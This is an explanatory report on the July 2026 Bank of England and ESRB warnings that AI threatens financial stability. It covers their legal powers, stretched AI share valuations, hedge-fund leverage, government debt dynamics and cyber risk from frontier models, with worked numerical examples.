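# The July 2026 warnings by the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board that AI threatens financial stability

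## What the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board warned of

On 7 July 2026 the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) named artificial intelligence (AI) as a growing threat to financial stability, the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through shocks. The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, did so in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), a review of risks that it publishes twice a year. The ESRB, the European Union body that monitors the financial system as a whole, issued a formal legal text, the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

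Both bodies were worried about cyberattacks, though neither forecast a crisis. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and banks might not be able to fix the flaws in time. The Bank also warned about the high share prices of AI companies, investors who had borrowed to buy those shares, and the debt AI companies were raising to build data centres.

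### Who issued the warnings, and with what legal force

The judgements in the Bank's report are those of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC). Parliament created the committee through the Financial Services Act 2012, which came into force on 1 April 2013, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The FPC's work is macroprudential, meaning it protects the financial system as a whole and leaves the supervision of individual firms to others. It must identify systemic risks and act to remove or reduce them. Subject to that duty, it must also support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment.

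The FPC has twelve voting members. Six are senior Bank officials, including the Governor, Andrew Bailey. Five are external members, and one runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and how firms treat customers. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

The law requires the committee to publish a Financial Stability Report twice a year, and the report goes to Parliament. About thirty of the July edition's 130 pages deal with AI, in one chapter on investment and markets and another on cyber risk. Most of the rest covers oil prices, government bonds, private lending, mortgages and bank capital rules.

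The FPC can give Directions to regulators and make formal Recommendations, both stronger instruments than a report. An annex to the Bank of England's report lists those in force. The two Recommendations outstanding on 26 June concerned the Pensions Regulator's remit and mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. The committee had no Recommendation outstanding on AI, but it set out its judgements, endorsed guidance that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had given firms in May, and urged firms to act on it.

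The ESRB has even less direct power. It supervises no banks, and the governments, EU institutions and supervisors it writes to decide what to do. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) established the ESRB, which is based in Frankfurt. The President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it, and the governors of the national central banks hold most of the votes on its General Board. The other votes belong to the ECB, the European Commission, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, and the ESRB's own scientific and technical advisers.

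Under Article 16 of the ESRB regulation, the ESRB issues a *warning* when it identifies a significant risk and, where it sees fit, a *recommendation* for dealing with such a risk. A recommendation must include a timeline. Article 17 requires those who receive it to tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what they have done, and to justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the answer inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, and if the recommendation is public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. Recipients of a warning have no such duty to respond, although the ESRB's tasks include monitoring what follows from its warnings.

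The July text is a warning, and its preamble cites Articles 16 and 18 (the latter governs publication) but not Article 17. The ESRB described it as a warning "of a general nature" and set no deadline in it. The only deadline for action, 31 October 2026, comes from a request that the ECB had made to the largest euro area banks as their supervisor. Much of the text still reads like advice, although it has no mechanism for requiring a reply. For instance, authorities "should" ensure that payment systems are adequately protected, and the EU "needs" measures that give it access to new models.

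The ESRB can adopt a warning by a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish one, the same share it needs to adopt a recommendation. The General Board must also inform the Council of member states' governments early enough for it to react. So the decision to publish had broad support, although a warning is milder than a recommendation. The Board will reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action when needed.

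The ESRB adopted its warning, numbered ESRB/2026/3, on 25 June. The FPC met the next day and finalised its report. Both bodies published on 7 July, and the warning appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July. The ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), added that its General Board had rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. The EU's three supervisory authorities declared their support on the same day as the press release, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

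### What each document covered

| Subject | Bank of England | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices of AI companies | Yes | No |
| Borrowing to buy shares | Yes | No |
| Debt for data centres and chips | Yes | No |
| Government debt, if hopes of AI-led growth fade | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks and hurried software repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Shared AI, cloud and software suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on AI developers abroad | Not as a separate risk | Yes, with a call for EU access to new models |
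| AI agents that trade or make payments | Yes, as a risk to watch | No |

The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published separate warnings on the same day. Only the Bank warned about share prices, leverage (using borrowing or derivatives to hold a position larger than one's own money would buy) and AI debt. The ESRB's warning was limited to cyber risk, including the dependence of European finance on a few AI and cloud companies.

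The ESRB's warning had a narrow subject, so it doesn't show that the ESRB thought AI shares were fairly priced. *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), the ESRB's summary of its June meeting, gives its view of markets. The Board judged that macro-financial risks had abated while cyber risk had become severe. The Bank, by contrast, thought several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to give way at the same time. This disagreement may come partly from different starting points. The Bank was comparing June with its report of December 2025, before war broke out in the Middle East. The ESRB had last met in March, when the war was a few weeks old and energy prices were high, and most things looked calmer by June. The ESRB's summary also warned that several shocks at once could pose a significant risk.

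Even on cyber risk, the two bodies differed somewhat. The ESRB judged that attackers are likely to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. The Bank treated that as an open question and sketched three scenarios, the best of which has defenders staying ahead. The ESRB also said frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, whereas the Bank cautioned that success in a test environment does not show that a model can reliably break into a well-defended company.

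The Bank uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models, whatever they are good at, while the ESRB uses it only for advanced models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations".

### When a loss becomes systemic

Both bodies exist to deal with systemic risk, which is the risk that a failure or loss spreads until the financial system can no longer provide its vital services. A large loss that does not spread in this way is not systemic. Under EU law, the disruption must also have the potential for "serious negative consequences for the real economy".

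Suppose a fund has put £100 million of its investors' money into shares, and the shares fall by 30%. The investors lose £30 million, but nobody has to sell anything, and payments and loans go on as before. Now suppose the fund had also borrowed £300 million and bought £400 million of shares in total. The same fall would cost it £120 million, which is more than its investors put in, so the lender would lose £20 million too. Long before that point, the lender would probably have asked for more security, and the fund would have had to sell shares, and perhaps government bonds, to raise the cash. Those sales push prices down for everyone else who borrowed to buy the same things. If enough funds are in this position at once, the banks that lend to them take losses, and companies and governments find it harder to borrow.

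The Bank said the risk of a sharp fall in share prices was high, but judged that such a fall by itself would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. It worried about what might amplify the fall. Stephen Blyth, an outside member of the FPC and a former trader, told Parliament's Treasury Committee a week later that volatility is not in itself a concern for financial stability but becomes one when something amplifies it (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

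A cyberattack can spread by other routes, without any movement in prices. If many banks run the same software or rent computing from the same supplier, a single flaw or outage can stop them all at once, and customers who cannot tell which banks are safe may lose confidence in the rest. The ESRB named suppliers of critical services, shared technology and widely used open-source components (software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse) as the places where this could happen.

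In its chapter on markets, the Bank of England described three ways AI can threaten the financial system. First, AI can create a new vulnerability. The Bank's example is concentration in some share indices, where a few AI companies now have so much weight that trouble at those companies affects the whole market. Second, AI can trigger an existing weakness. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for professionals and the rich, had borrowed heavily before anybody worried about AI earnings, and a disappointment over AI could force them to sell. Third, AI can cause a shock abroad that spreads to Britain. London's share indices contain few AI companies, so a crash would most likely start in the United States or East Asia and reach Britain by making credit more expensive and harder to get.

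These risks call for different remedies. Limits on borrowing would help whether or not AI was the trigger. The British authorities can do little about a crash that starts in New York except make sure that their own banks and markets can withstand it.

### How the warnings came about

The Bank had been writing about AI for more than a year. On 9 April 2025 the FPC published the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a paper on AI in the financial system, which set out four channels of risk that the committee still uses:

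- banks and insurers rely more on AI for their core financial decisions;
- traders and investors use more AI in financial markets;
- financial firms come to depend on the companies that supply AI services;
- attackers gain new abilities from AI, and the cyber threat from outside changes.

All four are about people *using* AI, inside finance or against it. None is about AI as something to invest in.

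AI investment was a prominent concern in the Bank's previous Financial Stability Report before July, published on 2 December 2025. The Bank estimated that investor enthusiasm for AI had pushed American shares to their most stretched valuations since the dotcom bubble and British shares to their highest since the global financial crisis, The Financial Express reported in *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The Bank also expected trillions of dollars of debt to fund AI's growth over the following five years, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The July report has two chapters on AI because it joined two lines of work, one on AI as a tool and one on AI as an investment.

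Two things changed between December and July. One, unrelated to AI, was the outbreak of war in the Middle East in late February 2026. The Strait of Hormuz closed, and oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Market interest rates rose around the world. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, and energy prices fell back to just above their prewar level.

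The war matters because the FPC was most worried about several weaknesses causing trouble at the same time. Higher interest rates strain companies and funds that have borrowed heavily, whatever they borrowed for. The Bank of England also noted that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyberattacks, which could hit when the financial system is already under stress. Early July was calm, but fighting had resumed by 14 July, when Bailey appeared before the Treasury Committee.

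The other change was a jump in what AI models could do. Bailey told the committee that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had "really kicked this off back in April". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were a clear improvement on earlier models in cyber tasks. When committee member Bobby Dean asked what the Bank had failed to foresee, Bailey replied that the developers had been surprised as well, and that he had discussed this with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

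That answer is fair about the speed, but the kind of risk was not a surprise. Cyber threats were already one of the four channels in April 2025, and the FPC had noted before the July report that rapid and unforeseen shifts were plausible. The ESRB's change of rating between March and June fits the same timing.

### The Bank's judgement of resilience

The Bank still judged that the UK financial system had remained resilient. Banks had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and plenty of cash and assets they could sell quickly. Past stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis, showed that they could keep lending through a severe energy shock and the accompanying downturn. Bank staff also modelled a crash in AI shares and found that its effects on the economy fell within the range those tests had covered.

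Households and companies also looked sound in aggregate. Their total debt was low by historical standards, and only a severe shock would bring the burden of servicing it back near previous peaks. The FPC considered some low-income households and smaller or heavily indebted companies more vulnerable, particularly companies that borrow from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly rather than through banks.

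The committee was confident enough to leave the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%, its neutral setting. This is extra capital that banks build up in ordinary times and may run down in bad ones. The committee also proposed to lower large banks' leverage requirements, by about 0.2 percentage points in aggregate according to Bailey's opening remarks at the *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2026). Before settling the change, the FPC wanted to check whether it might encourage more borrowing in markets, a risk it had warned about in the same report.

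Most of the evidence for resilience concerns financial losses. Capital, liquid assets and low household debt help when borrowers fail to repay or prices fall, but they help much less when a bank cannot make payments because its systems are down. The Bank was noticeably less sure about resilience to that kind of failure. It wrote that firms and authorities needed to revisit whether their ability to recover from a deep cyberattack, their arrangements for working together and the resilience of their main technology suppliers were still sufficient.

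In its next review, the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Bank of England again found the UK system resilient, after months of further war, higher bond yields and repeated swings in investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings. But it also judged that AI financing was tying markets more closely together, making trouble in one increasingly likely to spread to another, and that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat than in July.

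## Share prices and government debt that count on AI paying off

Shareholders and governments both stand to lose if AI brings in less money, or adds less to growth, than people now expect. Investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies because they expect large future profits. Governments with large debts hope that AI will make their economies grow faster and their debts easier to manage, and many of their lenders expect the same. The Bank of England warned in July that both the profits and the growth could fall short.

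### Stretched valuations and bubbles

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so investors usually judge its price against the company's earnings, the profit that belongs to shareholders. A valuation is *stretched* when the price is high relative to earnings by historical standards, which anyone can check. A *bubble* usually means that buyers have pushed prices above what any reasonable forecast of profits would support, often because they expect to resell at a higher price. A bubble is harder to establish than a stretched valuation because it requires showing which forecasts were reasonable.

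Suppose a company earns £1 a share and its shares cost £40, when £20 would be more usual. If earnings rise to £4 within a few years, investors who bought at £40 paid ten times the new earnings and have probably done well. If earnings stay at £1 and the price falls back to £20, they lose half their money. The valuation was equally stretched in both cases. Even the loss doesn't prove there was a bubble, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

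The Bank's warning depends only on prices being stretched and based on uncertain forecasts, because such prices can fall a long way whether or not they were a bubble.

### How expensive shares were

The Bank's main measure was the excess CAPE yield of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. CAPE is short for cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio. The calculation has four steps:

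1. Take the companies' earnings for each of the past ten years, adjust them for inflation, and average them. Averaging over a decade smooths out booms and recessions.
2. Divide the price of the index by those average earnings. The result is the CAPE.
3. Turn the ratio upside down, so that it shows earnings as a percentage of the price. This is the CAPE yield.
4. Subtract the interest on long-term government bonds after inflation. The remainder is the excess CAPE yield.

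If the index stands at 4,000 and average earnings are 100, the CAPE is 40 and the CAPE yield is 2.5%. If government bonds pay 1.5% after inflation, the excess yield is 1 percentage point, which is a rough guide to the extra return that shareholders can expect for taking more risk. With the index at 2,000, the CAPE would be 20, the CAPE yield 5% and the excess yield 3.5 points. A low excess yield means that shares are expensive compared with bonds. It can fall because share prices rise or because bonds pay more. In the first example, a rise in the bond rate from 1.5% to 2.5% would reduce the excess yield to zero without any change in share prices.

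In July the Bank of England reported that the excess yield was still edging down towards levels last seen in the dotcom bubble. Bailey went slightly further at the press conference, saying it had already fallen to those levels. In October 2025 the committee had pointed to the plain CAPE yield, which makes no comparison with bonds, as a sign that American share prices were stretched (Fortune, 2025). The measure is of little use for predicting when prices will fall. Shares kept rising after the October warning, and the S&P 500 gained about 10% between the December and July reports.

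The Bank also repeated the calculation without the 30 shares in the index that AI affects most, as listed by the American bank JP Morgan. The excess yield of the other companies was still around its lowest since 2007. Bailey concluded that optimism about AI could not fully explain high prices. He is probably right, which means a fall could start for reasons unrelated to AI. But the prices of the other companies may also reflect some optimism about AI, since investors may be paying more for companies that they expect to save money by using it.

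The CAPE is based on average earnings over the past decade, so it makes fast-growing companies look more expensive than they are. If earnings grew steadily from 40 to 160 over the decade, they would average 100. An index at 4,000 would then have a CAPE of 40 but cost only 25 times current earnings. The Bank also calculated the excess yield using forecasts of earnings three years ahead, and it was again low by historical standards. This version can err in the opposite direction, because shares will look cheap if the disputed forecasts are too high. Shares looked expensive on both versions, so that finding is fairly safe.

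The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, reached a similar view in its November stability report. Fan (樊, 2026) described the findings in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Share prices had fallen relative to expected earnings over the previous year because earnings forecasts had risen, but the ratio was still above its historical median. The extra return on shares over safe bonds was still near the bottom of its historical range.

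### An index that is half AI

The Bank of England estimated that AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by value in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022. The index accounts for about half the value of the world's shares, so its AI companies make up roughly a quarter of the world total. Shares in AI hardware makers rose fastest. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had gained 97% since the start of the year.

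When AI companies made up a quarter of the S&P 500, halving their value would have taken about 12% off the index, even if no other share moved. Now that they make up about half, it would take off 25%. People who save for a pension through a fund that tracks the index would bear that loss without having chosen to invest in AI.

The figure of one half depends on a broad definition of AI companies. The Bank counted the companies held by specialised AI investment funds, including Google's parent, Alphabet, which also sells a lot of advertising. So it doesn't follow that half of the index's profits come from AI. The Bank also used the index's June 2026 membership for every date, which leaves out companies that had dropped out by then. Neither point changes the overall finding much, because the rise since 2022 is so large.

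### What has to go right for AI companies

The Bank argues that investors value many AI companies on forecasts that earnings will grow strongly for years. Those forecasts can come true only if the companies build enough data centres, customers adopt AI and pay for it, and investors keep supplying money. If any of these conditions failed, the Bank argues, many share prices would fall together, and the effects on borrowing and spending would reach well beyond the technology industry.

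Blyth told the Treasury Committee that the rise in AI shares had coincided with very strong earnings, although the prices required "a very optimistic future earnings path". In the dotcom years, by contrast, investors bought shares in many companies that had no profits. However, much of the AI industry's revenue comes from within the industry. Five large companies, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Bank calls the hyperscalers, buy the chips and build the data centres. Strong profits at a chip maker therefore show that the hyperscalers are spending, but not that people outside the industry will pay enough for AI to make the spending worthwhile.

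The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, called the earnings expectations behind current prices "very ambitious". It added that circular financing, in which technology companies invest in their own customers, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

Data centres need chips, electricity, water for cooling and planning permission. A small number of specialised companies, many of them in East Asia, make the chips and the machines that produce them, so trouble at one supplier could delay projects around the world. At the July hearing, the committee member Bobby Dean cited a JP Morgan estimate that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year for a reasonable return, and asked whether physical limits made that impossible. Blyth did not think they did, but he agreed that power, cooling and planning were all risks to earnings. By November,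 uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development had begun to affect prices, and the Bank of England named it as one cause of the swings in markets.

AI's abilities are less in doubt. The Bank wrote in July that they had improved faster than many experts expected. It worried that customers who pay by use might find long, multi-step tasks too expensive, because these use more computing. It also worried that revenue might lag well behind AI's abilities, because businesses take time to trust a new tool.

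The companies also need investors to keep lending to them and buying their shares. They increasingly rely on debt, which makes them more dependent on calm markets.

Disappointment at one company would therefore probably spread to others. If the hyperscalers cut spending, chip makers and builders would lose revenue, and companies that rent the computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have less room to grow. The Bank expected a "large and correlated" revision of earnings in such a case. Good news about AI can also lower some share prices. Early in 2026, shares in some ordinary software companies fell after new AI products led investors to doubt those companies' future.

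### Whether AI is raising productivity

In the long run, both the profits and the hoped-for economic growth depend on AI making people more productive. Economists disagree widely about how much it will. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, a speech by a member of the ECB's Executive Board, collected some of the estimates:

- The economist Daron Acemoglu put the total gain in productivity over ten years at no more than 0.66%.
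- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points *a year* to the growth of output per worker in countries that adopt it widely, such as the United States and Britain.
- The bank Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 points a year.
- The consultancy McKinsey thought that AI and other automation together could add as much as 3.4 points a year.

These forecasts date from 2023 to 2025, before the latest models. The lowest may therefore underestimate what AI can do, but better models don't remove the other obstacles. Lane mentioned a "weakest link" problem, in which any tasks that are hard to automate hold back the whole process, however fast the rest becomes.

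The evidence from individual workplaces is encouraging. In one experiment that Lane described, access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals took over writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. In a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Measured gains across whole economies are much smaller. One explanation is that companies must first spend money and effort reorganising their work, which lowers measured productivity before it rises.

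AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier inventions did. An ECB survey found that the share of employees in the euro area who use AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The internet and the personal computer each took about a decade to reach that level. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that AI might be quicker, but that electricity and computers had both taken longer to raise productivity than people expected.

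AI can also raise growth before it makes anybody more productive, because building data centres is economic activity. The Bank of England reported in July that AI spending was already supporting investment in the United States and exports in East Asia. It described wider productivity gains as possible in the medium term. The distinction matters for financial stability because productivity gains last when share prices fall, whereas construction stops when the money runs out.

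In a lecture in Zurich on 9 November, Bailey said that AI investment helped explain why the British economy had done better than expected. He added that investors might be counting on gains that arrive late or not at all (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity*, 2026).

Even large productivity gains would not guarantee profits for AI companies. If several companies sell similar models, competition may pass most of the benefit on to their customers. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, after a muted response to its latest model. Two months of flat revenue at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI in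 general, since some customers may have gone to competitors. But investors who had assumed steady growth at OpenAI when valuing its suppliers had reason to reconsider those valuations.

### The Bank's crash scenario

Bank of England staff tested what a crash in AI shares would do to the British economy. In their scenario, described in the Bank's July report, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. The crash starts in the United States, where share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over safe government bonds, rise by 3.5 percentage points. The dollar loses value and stays low.

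A 45% fall in the S&P 500 would be severe. If AI companies are half of the index and no other share moves, they would have to lose 90% of their value to cause it. A smaller fall in AI shares would be enough if other shares also fell, for example if AI companies lost 60% and the rest lost 30%.

British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points in the scenario. Higher credit spreads, which make borrowing more expensive, account for about 50% of the fall, and lower share prices for about 36%. British companies are exposed because they borrow in markets where borrowing costs depend on investor sentiment abroad. A company taking out a new £100 million loan would pay £3.5 million more in interest each year, and might well postpone an investment instead of borrowing.

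The Bank judged that British banks could bear this because the economic damage was no worse than in two tests they had already passed, the 2024 Desk-Based Stress Test and the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test. This is good evidence about losses from households and companies failing to repay, but weaker evidence about losses that reach banks directly from the markets, for instance through their lending to hedge funds.

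The scenario's most important omission is stress in government bond markets. Debt rose relative to GDP, but the markets for US Treasuries and gilts (American and British government bonds) kept working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure. Investors normally buy government bonds when they are frightened, and use them as security for loans. If bonds fell in price along with shares, investors would have no obvious safe asset to buy, and lenders would ask for more security when cash was already scarce.

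The Bank does not mention an energy shock or cyberattack alongside the crash in its description of the scenario, although the FPC's main worry was that several things might go wrong together. The scenario therefore supports only the conclusion that Britain's banks could withstand a very large fall in AI shares if the rest of the system kept working.

### Why government debt depends on growth

Economists usually measure a government's debt as a percentage of GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. Interest makes the debt grow, and economic growth makes GDP grow, so the ratio depends on which is faster. A common approximation is:

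change in debt ratio ≈ debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is what the government borrows in a year, excluding interest payments. The Bank calls the interest rate on government debt minus the economy's growth rate the growth-adjusted interest rate. Both rates include inflation.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 4% and the primary deficit is zero. If the economy also grows by 4%, debt stays at 100% of GDP. If it grows by only 3%, the ratio rises by about one percentage point a year, reaching about 110% after ten years, even with no extra government spending. To hold the ratio steady, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about 1% of GDP.

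Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the British economy had grown by about 1.5% a year for 17 years, after growing by about 2.5% a year before that. If the old rate had continued, with the same shocks and the same fiscal policy, he thought public debt would be about 10 percentage points of GDP lower. He called the calculation naive, but it shows the scale of growth's effect on public debt.

By the same arithmetic, if the interest rate and the growth rate both start at 4% and debt starts at 100% of GDP, the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra annual growth from AI would lower the debt ratio by roughly 4 to 12 points over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate would lower it by about one point. Investors who expect the OECD's figures but come to believe Acemoglu's would have good reason to find government debt less attractive.

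The Bank of England said markets currently expect growth from AI to help keep government debt sustainable. If that expectation changed, investors might demand higher interest straight away, especially from countries whose debts are already large and rising. The interest rate in the formula would then go up as the growth rate went down. Governments would pay the higher rate only on new borrowing, but many have been borrowing for shorter periods, so they have to refinance sooner. Britain is better placed than most, because its debt still has one of the longest average terms in the OECD.

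The Bank's argument about government debt has less evidence behind it than its argument about shares. The logic is sound, but the Bank did not estimate how much growth bond investors were expecting from AI, and they may have been expecting very little.

AI can also raise interest rates. Building data centres takes a great deal of money, and if people do not save more, the companies that build them must compete with other borrowers for the same savings. That pushes interest rates up for everyone, including governments. If AI added half a point to both growth and interest rates, governments would be no better off by the formula. In July the Bank of England saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow, but by November it wrote that AI investment "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates", meaning rates after inflation.

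In several advanced economies, government bond yields, the interest rates investors earn at current prices, were by then near their highest levels in almost two decades. AI was at most one of the causes. The Bank attributed the rise in Britain mainly to expectations that central banks would raise interest rates because of energy prices and resilient growth. In France, fiscal and political uncertainty played a larger part.

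The opposing effect could also soften a crash. If investment in AI collapsed, demand for savings would fall, and interest rates might fall with it, giving governments some relief. Something similar happened on a small scale on 4 December, when AI shares fell heavily. Xinhua reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.08% to 5.02% that day as investors looked for safety. A weak report on American jobs probably contributed, so the episode is only limited evidence. Still, yields moved in the opposite direction to the one the Bank feared. Its fear may apply more to a lasting loss of faith in AI's effect on growth than to a one-day fall in technology shares.

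### The dispute over the word "bubble"

The Bank's officials avoided calling AI shares a bubble outright. At the Treasury Committee on 14 July, Bobby Dean asked them whether the risks were similar to those of the dotcom bubble, or worse. Blyth said it was a good comparison in terms of high valuations and concentration, but that "it is not clear that it is necessarily a bubble", because earnings were strong. When Dean asked whether a crash was closer than a year before, Blyth said this was hard to predict, but that a crash would do more damage because borrowing had grown. Later in the same exchange, however, he spoke of what might follow "when the bubble bursts".

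Bailey raised another problem besides the slow arrival of productivity gains. He said "everybody is currently priced to win", but in history not everybody wins. He recalled that Netscape, not Google, was the first company to dominate internet browsing. The internet became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped, but this did not help investors who had backed the wrong company.

Bailey's point can be extended to argue that AI companies as a group are overpriced. If five companies compete for a market that will one day yield profits of £100 billion a year, and investors value each as if it will get half, each price may look defensible by itself, but together the companies would need profits of £250 billion a year. Shares priced this way are too expensive even if the technology succeeds. Bailey offered no figures to show that AI shares are priced this way. Blyth is more cautious, accepting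 that the optimistic forecasts might come true.

Comparisons with past investment booms are inconclusive. According to Fan, the Federal Reserve found that the pace of data-centre investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecommunications boom, which ended in a crash. But it also noted an important difference, which is that the hyperscalers' existing businesses bring in a lot of cash, and this had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

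In the autumn, investors began to value AI companies quite differently from one another. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, while investors paid a premium for shares in Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that investors expect every AI company to win.

### Share listings and prices up to December 2026

Until 2026, people who wanted to invest in the leading AI developers on the stock market mostly had to buy shares in their suppliers and partners, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. This changed with a series of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion in June. Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut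 after record IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, with the company valued at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

The Bank of England had expected such listings and saw both benefits and risks in them. Raising money by selling shares is safer for the financial system than borrowing, because the company never has to repay it. But large listings could make the indices even more concentrated, and they would test investors' willingness to put more money into AI. Funds that track an index add to this concentration, because they must buy whatever joins the index, at any price. The ECB's November review included a special feature on the risks from large IPOs and passive investing.

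Investors were willing to buy Anthropic's shares despite poor market conditions. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though the main American indices were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). However, the sum raised was only about a twentieth of the company's value, so the price reflects the views of investors in a small part of it.

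The seven-month lows put American shares below their level in late June, when the Bank finished its report. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), and later regained some of it. The S&P 500 rose by 1.6% on 27 November as investors bought AI shares that had fallen, but both it and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

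This was the sharp fall the Bank had warned of, but it was far smaller than the one in the Bank's scenario and stayed largely within the stock market. The Bank found that hedge funds had made some of the moves larger by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. That fits its judgement that a fall in share prices is unlikely to threaten financial stability by itself. The episode is weak evidence about a fall several times as large, which might force investors with heavy losses to sell government bonds too.

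The recovery continued on 1 December, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,404 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), but it ended on 4 December, when the news about OpenAI's revenue helped to push the index down 1.5% to 7,297. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The day's losses erased the week's gain (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026), though most shares outside technology held up better. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point the following week. Higher rates tend to make shares look more expensive relative to bonds, even when share prices stay the same.

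## Borrowed money in the stock market

Leverage can turn a modest fall in share prices into a large one, because indebted investors may have to sell. It can also pass losses on to the banks that lent the money. At the July press conference, Bailey said the growth of leverage in stock markets was the most notable way the financial system had become more vulnerable since December. Most of the borrowers the Bank worried about were hedge funds, but private investors had also been buying leveraged funds.

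### How a fall in prices forces sales

Suppose a hedge fund has 100 of its own money, borrows 200 and buys 300 of shares. It wants to keep its holdings at three times its own money. Then the shares fall by 10%.

| | Shares | Debt | Own money | Shares ÷ own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 200 | 100 | 3.0 |
| After a 10% fall | 270 | 200 | 70 | 3.9 |
| After selling 60 of shares | 210 | 140 | 70 | 3.0 |

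The loss of 30 comes entirely out of the fund's own money, because its debt stays the same. Its leverage therefore rises to almost four, although it has bought nothing. To get back to three, it must sell shares worth 60, twice what it lost, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

If the selling lowers prices by another 2%, the fund must sell a further 8.4. How far prices fall depends on who is willing to buy. If investors without debts step in after a small fall, the later rounds of selling are small. If they hold back, or if many leveraged funds own the same shares, prices can fall a long way.

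Lenders can force funds to sell more. If the fund's lender becomes worried after the first fall and lowers the limit from three times to two and a half times, the fund must sell 95 instead of 60.

The example leaves out *short selling*, which many hedge funds use to bet against some shares. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. A fund with 300 of shares and 250 of short positions would lose only 5 if everything fell by 10%. But if it owned chip makers and had bet against software companies, it could lose heavily if only chip makers fell. So the danger depends on what the funds hold as well as how much they borrow.

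### What hedge funds have borrowed

Hedge funds get most of their leverage in shares from *prime brokers*, bank units that lend them money and securities against collateral. In July the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' equity prime brokerage balances, a measure of this financing, were at a record. Information from supervisors indicated that they had grown by about 40% worldwide in a year. Market participants had also told the Bank that hedge funds had concentrated their shareholdings in particular sectors, such as semiconductors.

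Some of that 40% probably reflects the rise in share prices since December. If the 300 of shares in the example gain 10%, the fund has 130 of its own money. It can then borrow another 60 and hold 390 of shares. Its debt grows by 30%, from 200 to 260, while its leverage stays at three. Funds may also have taken in new money from their investors.

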